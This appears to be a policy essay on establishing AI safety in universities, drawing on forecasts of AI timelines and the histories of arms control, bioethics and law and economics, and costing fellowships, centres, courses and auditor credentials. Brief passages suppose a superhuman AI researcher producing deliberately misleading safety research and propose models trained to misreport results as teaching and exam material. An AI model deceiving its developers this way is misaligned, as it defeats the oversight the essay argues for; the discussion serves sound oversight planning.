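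The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that is far too long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up the AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

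Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

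They then extrapolate several trends. Improvement in AI's "research taste", or its judgement about which experiments are worth running, points to July or September 2027. Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated points to late 2027. Among the runs of their full model that match the factor of 1.7, the median date is February 2027, though it is later if the runs must also match slower progress in May 2026. These methods are not independent, since several rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's estimate of its progress.

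The forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They say their new calculations may contain errors but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. A forecast that moves this far in three months could move again in either direction, but a university that waits for agreement will lose time if these forecasters are right.

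The table applies the earlier fields' timings to a university that starts in early 2027.

| What the university sets up | How long it took before | When it would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships, as at Harvard | Less than a year from the grant | By early 2028 |
| A permanent centre, as at Harvard | About five years from the first grant | 2032 |
| A computer science doctorate | 5.7 years (median) | 2033, for a student who starts in autumn 2027 |
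| A centre that grows out of a course, as at Stanford | 13 years | 2040 |

How slowly a university moves depends on what it is trying to set up. Harvard's programme had fellows at work almost five years before it became a permanent centre on 1 July 1978, the date given in the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978*. Stanford's 13 years are also misleading, because CISAC's founders were teaching and training people long before it formally opened.

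Retraining experienced people is also faster than training new ones. Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control* describes Stanford's mid-career fellowships for scientists, one of which Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut, was about to take up after leaving NASA. Sidney Drell, who helped run the Stanford centre, wanted to "restock the talent pool of scientists who can be critics" or consultants. An experienced computer security researcher could move into AI safety through a similar fellowship.

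But even a fellow who starts in autumn 2027 would arrive too late to affect what a company does that spring. If the forecast is right, the people best placed to make the first superhuman AI researchers safe are those who already know the work. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down, which would give universities more time. The urgency of their forecast alone is therefore not a reason to give up on slower institutions.

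In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree about what determines how fast society changes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology. For example, AI may soon find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. On this view, someone has to work out how to test drugs more quickly without making patients less safe, and a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish in time to help.

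The two forecasts are partly about different events. A company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals, courts and schools take another 15 years to adapt. Someone who mainly fears that the company will lose control of its AI should fund people who can act now, while someone who mainly fears what happens as AI spreads through society has time to train PhD students and build a slow but lasting centre. The forecasters disagree more sharply about whether very capable AI would push slow institutions aside, which Kapoor and colleagues doubt.

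Their view supports the case for moving AI safety into universities less than it might seem to. They call existing institutions a source of stability but also say these institutions need serious reform, and they started a non-profit to do the work they propose.

### What happened to fields that stayed outside

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology show the risk of ignoring established scientists when building a new field. According to Muehlhauser, their advocates' early publicity annoyed scientists in the closest fields, some of whom wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. The advocates also disparaged cryobiology and chemistry, which offended the two fields most likely to supply them with recruits and research funds.

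The cryobiologists retaliated. They reportedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out. They also threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Most of these details come from Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who had reason to resent them. When the American government began spending heavily on nanotechnology, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had popularized the idea of building machines atom by atom. It funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science instead.

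Muehlhauser is "very uncertain" whether any of this made much difference. He acknowledges that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built the machines Drexler imagined, and scientists may have had good reasons to keep their distance. Because advocates' behavior is easier to change than a flawed idea, and Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded AI safety, he had a reason to look for mistakes a funder could correct.

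Another of his cases suggests that a new field can be rude to established specialists and still be accepted. Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Douglas Baird, later dean of its law school, recalled that people like Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then explain that everything its specialists said was "100 percent wrong". The specialists would reply that they were only 80 per cent wrong. Law schools hired the newcomers anyway. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended training seminars set up by Henry Manne, one of the field's organizers.

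Unlike Drexler, Posner and his colleagues worked inside law schools, had funding from conservative foundations for their programmes, and had ideas that other lawyers could use at once. It is hard to say which of these advantages mattered most. The comparison suggests that a newcomer with a university post can get away with being ruder than one without.

AI safety has had some of the same troubles as cryonics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, drew many researchers into the field with online essays and Harry Potter fan fiction. Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong led some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people are most confident and know least. Yet computer science departments did not exclude the field permanently, and their students now want to study it. Researchers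 can test many of the field's claims on real AI systems, whereas cryonicists could not test revival. This supports the explanation that a field's ideas matter more than its members' conduct, although better conduct might have brought the students in sooner.

### The companies and the machines

AI safety differs from all three earlier fields in two ways that limit how far their history applies. The companies that create the risk also employ many of the people who understand it best, and AI now does part of the research.

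The overlap between experts on a danger and the people who make it has some precedent. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many elite physicists advised the American government on weapons. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* describes how they also used their influence to push for arms control, which helped produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But many of these physicists were professors, and the government they advised answered to voters, whereas a safety researcher at a frontier lab depends on a business for a salary, access to its models and permission to publish.

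The main lesson of bioethics is that outsiders can become the recognized experts by taking up questions that a profession neglects, as the American Medical Association did for decades with the questions bioethicists took up. This lesson applies less well to AI safety, because AI companies already have safety teams, publish research and offer governments advice. Officials who want an expert can call one of the companies, so a university group would have to show that its advice was better or more honest.

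The lesson about training successors is also weaker. IBM is the only large manufacturer on Harvard's list of former fellows, whereas a frontier lab can offer a new computer science PhD far more than a university or a government can. A university might therefore train people for the companies it hoped to check. Some of these people would make the companies safer, but they could no longer criticize them from outside. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, advises universities not to enter a "compensation arms race" with the industry, which they would presumably lose.

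Environmental science is also a poor guide to how outsiders could measure the danger from AI. A chemist can sample a river without permission from the factory upstream, but nobody outside a company can test its unreleased model unless the company consents or a law requires it to give access.

Unlike the earlier fields, AI safety studies a danger that could help with the research. Frazier cites OpenAI's figure that, for its median researcher, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. In their early years, bioethics and arms control mainly lacked paid time for people to think, which foundations could supply. If agents can do much of the work, a donor may now achieve more by funding computing power than by funding another fellow.

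Cheap AI labour could help a small university group catch up, and the article on Schneier's blog argues that AI could help junior researchers with few resources. But AI companies have better agents and get them first. Human judgement also still seems scarce. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when a computer can check the answer and when nobody has defined success in advance. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

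If that gap closes, the history of these fields will be little help in estimating how many researchers AI safety needs or how long they take to train, but it will still be relevant to who checks the work. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend. Such a system could produce safety research that is wrong or deliberately misleading, and the company that built it would have commercial reasons to accept the results. Someone outside the company would need enough knowledge, access and job security to say that the results were wrong.

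## Ways to build a university home for AI safety

A university can give a critic of the AI companies a secure job, but it can less easily provide knowledge of the newest models or access to them. A donor or dean who wants to build up AI safety could choose among five arrangements: posts in existing departments, an endowed centre, a required course for computing students, an independent institute beside a university, and a credential for people who evaluate or audit AI systems. Each resembles something an older field has tried, and they differ greatly in cost and speed.

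### Posts in existing departments

Law and economics developed inside law schools and never needed its own departments. Henry Manne, its most effective organizer, failed at first. Gindis and Medema (2025), in *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics*, recount that in 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law schools and economists to form a joint committee. The committee held only one event, a one-day discussion at Stanford in 1969 of an economist's study of liability for defective products. It then ran short of money, and the associations let it lapse. Gindis and Medema (2022) write that it failed mainly because "no one, save for Manne, was deeply invested in this effort".

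Manne did better with ventures he controlled. In 1971 he started a summer school in economics for law professors, who already had posts, so nobody had to create jobs for them. In 1974 he founded a Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami that could attract regular funding. He also organized fellowships that paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic jobs, mostly in law schools, according to Muehlhauser.

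From 1976 the centre also taught economics to federal judges, in a two-week, all-expenses-paid course at a beachside hotel. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares the judges' decisions before and after they attended. Afterwards, appeals judges were about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against regulatory agencies in labour and environmental cases, and trial judges were about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The centre took applicants in the order they applied, so it could not pick the judges who seemed easiest to persuade. But judges chose when to apply, and Ash and colleagues can't fully rule out that some were already becoming more conservative.

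Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of this. Manne also invited liberal economists to teach, but George Priest, a regular instructor, observed that they got topics on which their politics hardly mattered: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." A similar course on AI could strongly influence judges and regulators, which is a good reason not to let AI companies pay for it.

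The John M. Olin Foundation brought law and economics into elite law schools. It spent more than $68 million on the field between 1977 and 2002, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*, an admiring account from an association of donors. This averages less than $3 million a year, spread over more than ten universities. The foundation expected less prominent schools to copy Harvard, Yale and Chicago, and they did. Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics*, which began in 1987, supports research by professors and students, runs seminars and awards fellowships.

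Some of the money may have changed little. A former Olin fellow at Yale recalled that the law school based aid only on need, so the foundation was paying for scholarships the school would otherwise have funded.

Manne and Olin also had two advantages that AI safety may lack. In *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* (2026), Gindis and Medema argue that Manne's success depended on law schools already wanting more social science and on the failure of a rival movement based on sociology to establish itself. Computer science students show a comparable demand for AI safety, but it is less clear that law and policy students do.

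The other advantage was that the ideas suited people with money. Muehlhauser suspects that free-market ideas in general spread largely because they benefited big companies and their owners, and warns that the same methods may work less well for other movements. In AI safety, a company can profit from research that makes its models more reliable, but research on how governments could stop it from training a model threatens its business. Donors without a stake in the industry should therefore pay first for posts in research on government controls. They should also require the university to create a new post, since many recipients of MacArthur's 2003 grants used the money for existing ones, and to keep the post in the same subject when its first holder leaves.

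### An endowed centre

The obvious models are the arms-control centres at Harvard and Stanford, which lasted and trained government advisers but drifted into other subjects and kept needing grants.

Suppose such a centre spends $5 million a year and draws 4.5 per cent of its endowment annually. It would need an endowment of about $111 million. The average institution in NACUBO-Commonfund's survey of 657 American endowments drew 4.9 per cent in the 2025 financial year, and at that rate the centre would need about $102 million.

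The higher rate would be risky. The endowments in the survey earned an average of 6.6 per cent a year over 25 years, so a 4.5 per cent draw would have left 2.1 per cent for growth. American prices rose by about 2.5 per cent a year over that period, so even at the lower rate the endowment would slowly have lost purchasing power. These figures don't include a large computing bill. Every extra $1 million a year for computing would require about $22 million more in the endowment.

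UNC-Chapel Hill's *Standard on Endowment Types Gift Minimums* requires a $5 million gift to create and fully fund one new senior post. A $2 million gift endows a professorship but does not fully fund a new job. At $5 million each, $111 million would pay for 22 senior professors and no other staff.

The same $5 million a year would pay for many more people in a fellowship programme. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the AI safety training programme, wrote while raising money for 2026 that each additional fellow cost $40,800. At that price, $5 million would cover about 120 fellows a year, though the $40,800 probably leaves out some of the programme's fixed costs.

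MATS's current terms are more generous. For the 12-week programme that starts in January 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing. A technical fellow who used the whole computing allowance would cost about $62,000 before housing, meals and travel, so $5 million would cover at most about 80 such fellows.

The two options would provide similar amounts of working time. Each year, the 22 professors would contribute 22 person-years, and the 80 to 120 fellows would contribute between 18 and 28. The options differ in who does the work and how long they stay. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but some of them would have done so anyway.

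A fellowship programme can start with the first $5 million and stop if it fails. A centre needs far more money up front, but it could still be employing critics of AI companies in 2050. To do that, it would need control over its own appointments, which the Future of Humanity Institute lacked.

### A required course for computing students

A required course reaches students who would never have chosen the subject. Medical ethics became required at almost every American medical school, but there is little good evidence that the courses changed how doctors behave.

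Computing would need a different way to make the course compulsory. Medical schools answer to a powerful accreditor, and their graduates need a licence to practise. Programmers don't need a licence, and a well-known computing department can attract students without a specialist accreditor's approval. Universities would probably have to adopt the course one at a time, unless large employers started asking for it.

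The course could be easier to test than one in medical ethics. A lecturer could plant a flaw in a small model, such as a tendency to misreport its results, and see whether students find it. This would show whether they had learned a skill, but not whether they would use it when an employer was rushing to release a product. The lecturer would have to update the exercises every year, so the university would need to pay someone who works on the subject.

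This arrangement costs the least per student of the five, and it could persuade a few students to specialize. By itself, it would not produce many people able to challenge a frontier lab's research.

### An institute beside a university

An independent institute can hire whom it likes and change subjects quickly, as the Hastings Center did in bioethics and the Centre for the Governance of AI has done since leaving Oxford. Manne's centre had some of this freedom even though it belonged to universities. It kept its programmes when it moved from Miami to Emory in 1980 and later to George Mason.

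An institute cannot award degrees or offer tenure on its own, and it can miss out on benefits meant for academics. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme that offers free access to the company's models, but only to selected degree-granting institutions with a lot of research activity. Each participant can invite up to four collaborators, but only from the same institution.

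An AI safety institute would benefit from a formal agreement with a nearby university. Some of its staff could hold joint appointments and supervise doctoral students, while the institute kept control of its money and most of its hiring. The agreement should also let the institute leave with its funds and its name, so that it does not stay in order to keep its name, which was part of the reason the Future of Humanity Institute stayed at Oxford.

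### A credential for evaluators and auditors

A credential could help a government or company decide whom to trust to test a powerful model. Hospital ethics consultants have been able to earn a similar certificate since 2018, but few have, partly because no law requires it.

AI evaluators may get that legal support sooner. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in the House of Representatives whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". If Congress required outside evaluations, companies would need people to do them, and someone would have to decide who was qualified.

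The examination could also test the job more directly than the multiple-choice test for ethics consultants does. Examiners could give candidates several models, some trained to misbehave in particular ways, and count the faults each candidate found and the false alarms each raised. Evaluators would also get better feedback than ethicists do, because users may later discover a dangerous ability that an evaluation missed.

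The best examination for this year's models could be out of date next year, so an auditor's certificate would have to expire quickly. A university could run the examination, provided it did not also sell evaluations to AI companies. Qualified auditors would still need access to a model, information about it and enough computing power to test it, or the credential would mostly help companies look well supervised.

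### What academics can get now

Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 offer academics computing power or access to models, but they mostly help people use AI for science rather than scrutinize AI companies.

OpenAI's programme began with 10,000 researchers in the summer of 2026 and should reach 100,000 through 2027. Applicants must prove their affiliation and describe their research. By default, the company does not train its models on participants' data. The programme offers already released models for work in science, mathematics and engineering, so it does little for someone who wants to examine a model before release.

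American public funding has similar limits. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects academics with computers, data and models from government agencies and companies. Its pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The National Science Foundation (NSF) has now awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent version. The money pays for operations but not research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's listing of the original call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR's goals include AI interpretability and security, so safety researchers have a reasonable case when they apply.

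The NSF is also starting a $100 million programme for up to ten regional hubs. It will pay for coordination, technical staff and training, while states, universities, companies and donors pool the computing power. The hubs will train lecturers and develop teaching materials, which could help a university add safety to its computing courses.

Britain's Alignment Project is much closer to what AI safety needs. In 2025 it awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, can add cloud computing, credits for commercial models and advice from its researchers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists Anthropic among the funders, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that those two companies have since joined. Researchers apply to a government-led project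 instead of to a company, which should make it easier to use the companies' money without having to please them.

These schemes can also be short-lived. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, left out three programmes because their deadlines had passed before it recorded their pages. A doctoral student who relies on such a scheme may lose access halfway through a thesis.

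*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes clearer rules for access. Companies and evaluators would agree in advance on how far evaluators can get into the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper sets out levels of access that match the requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Because it relies on public information, these levels may not match the access that companies already give.

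*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes letting anyone use limited models for learning, having researchers register for stronger ones, and reserving the most capable for vetted organizations and purposes. This could help a well-known university centre, which would probably pass the vetting, and hurt a lone critic. These effects would depend largely on whether AI companies did the vetting themselves.

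### Safeguards and their price

The earlier fields suggest several ways to protect a centre, all of which cost something.

| Safeguard | What it could mean in practice | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable gift terms | An outside body checks the accounts each year and can move the endowment if the university breaks its promises | Some universities will refuse the gift, and strict terms can tie a centre to an outdated problem |
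| Hiring power | The centre appoints and promotes its own faculty | About $5 million of endowment per senior post at UNC's price, and resistance from departments |
| Several funders | No donor supplies more than a quarter of the budget | More time spent raising money, and more donors to avoid offending |
| Disclosure | Each report names its funders, and the centre publishes its gift contracts | Donors who want to stay anonymous will go elsewhere |
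| Limits on frontier-lab money | The centre takes no company money for work that judges the companies, and caps it for other work | Less money for computing and fewer joint projects |
| Secure access | A company agrees not to withdraw access because of a critical finding | Security staff, vetting and sometimes a delay before publication |

Disclosure is the easiest measure to adopt, and a new centre has little excuse not to adopt it from the start. Gift terms are also fairly easy to set if the donor negotiates them before handing over the money. Cornell apparently left part of its promise to Ford unfulfilled for decades, partly because nobody had the job of checking.

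The limits on company money are harder to reconcile with secure access. Free use of a model is also a gift, so a centre that refuses a company's money may still depend on its goodwill to do any research. A cap on company funding should therefore count free computing and model credits at their market price. For work that judges a particular company, the centre would need access through a government body or a legal requirement, because the company could decline to renew a voluntary agreement.

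Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, partly to avoid accusations that he was recruiting judges his contributors had targeted. A shared access scheme could add a similarly easy safeguard by setting a minimum standard and then choosing among qualified applicants by lottery, so that no company could quietly favour friendly researchers.

### One form or several?

Farrell (2009), in *Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics*, draws on Steven Teles's history to compare Olin's strategy with Manne's later one. Olin gained great influence by paying established law schools to take up law and economics, but the schools could use the money in ways the foundation disliked, and its free-market ideas became weaker as they spread. Manne turned George Mason's law school into a centre for libertarian thought, which kept its principles but had less influence on the rest of the profession. Farrell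 thinks the weaker version of Olin's ideas was still a major victory, because it convinced moderate officials that a preference for markets was politically neutral.

One reason to concentrate on one form is the shortage of experienced people. A field that cannot fill 22 senior posts should not try to open five centres. Protecting an unreleased model from theft also requires security staff and equipment, and duplicating these on every campus would be wasteful. Manne's joint committee also shows how easily a project can fail when many respected people support it but only one cares enough to do the work.

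A mixture makes sense because the forms fail for different reasons. A fellowship programme can collapse when a donor leaves, a centre can lose its dean's support, and a required course can survive while becoming superficial. A mixture also suits a field whose members disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Fellowships can help within a year, while most permanent posts will matter only if the danger is far enough off for universities to make use of them.

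A single donor usually does better to concentrate its money. Dividing the illustrative $111 million equally among five projects would leave the centre about $22 million, enough for four senior professors at UNC's price. A mixture of projects is safer for the field as a whole, and different donors can fund different parts of it.

The order of these steps also matters. Manne began by training professors who already had jobs, and most of Olin's programmes at elite law schools came more than a decade later, when there were more people for those schools to hire. AI safety could likewise start with fellowships and short courses for existing professors, then add endowed posts as good candidates appear. Negotiations over access to models would need to start early, because neither fellows nor professors can check a company's newest system without it, and securing it may take longer than hiring them.
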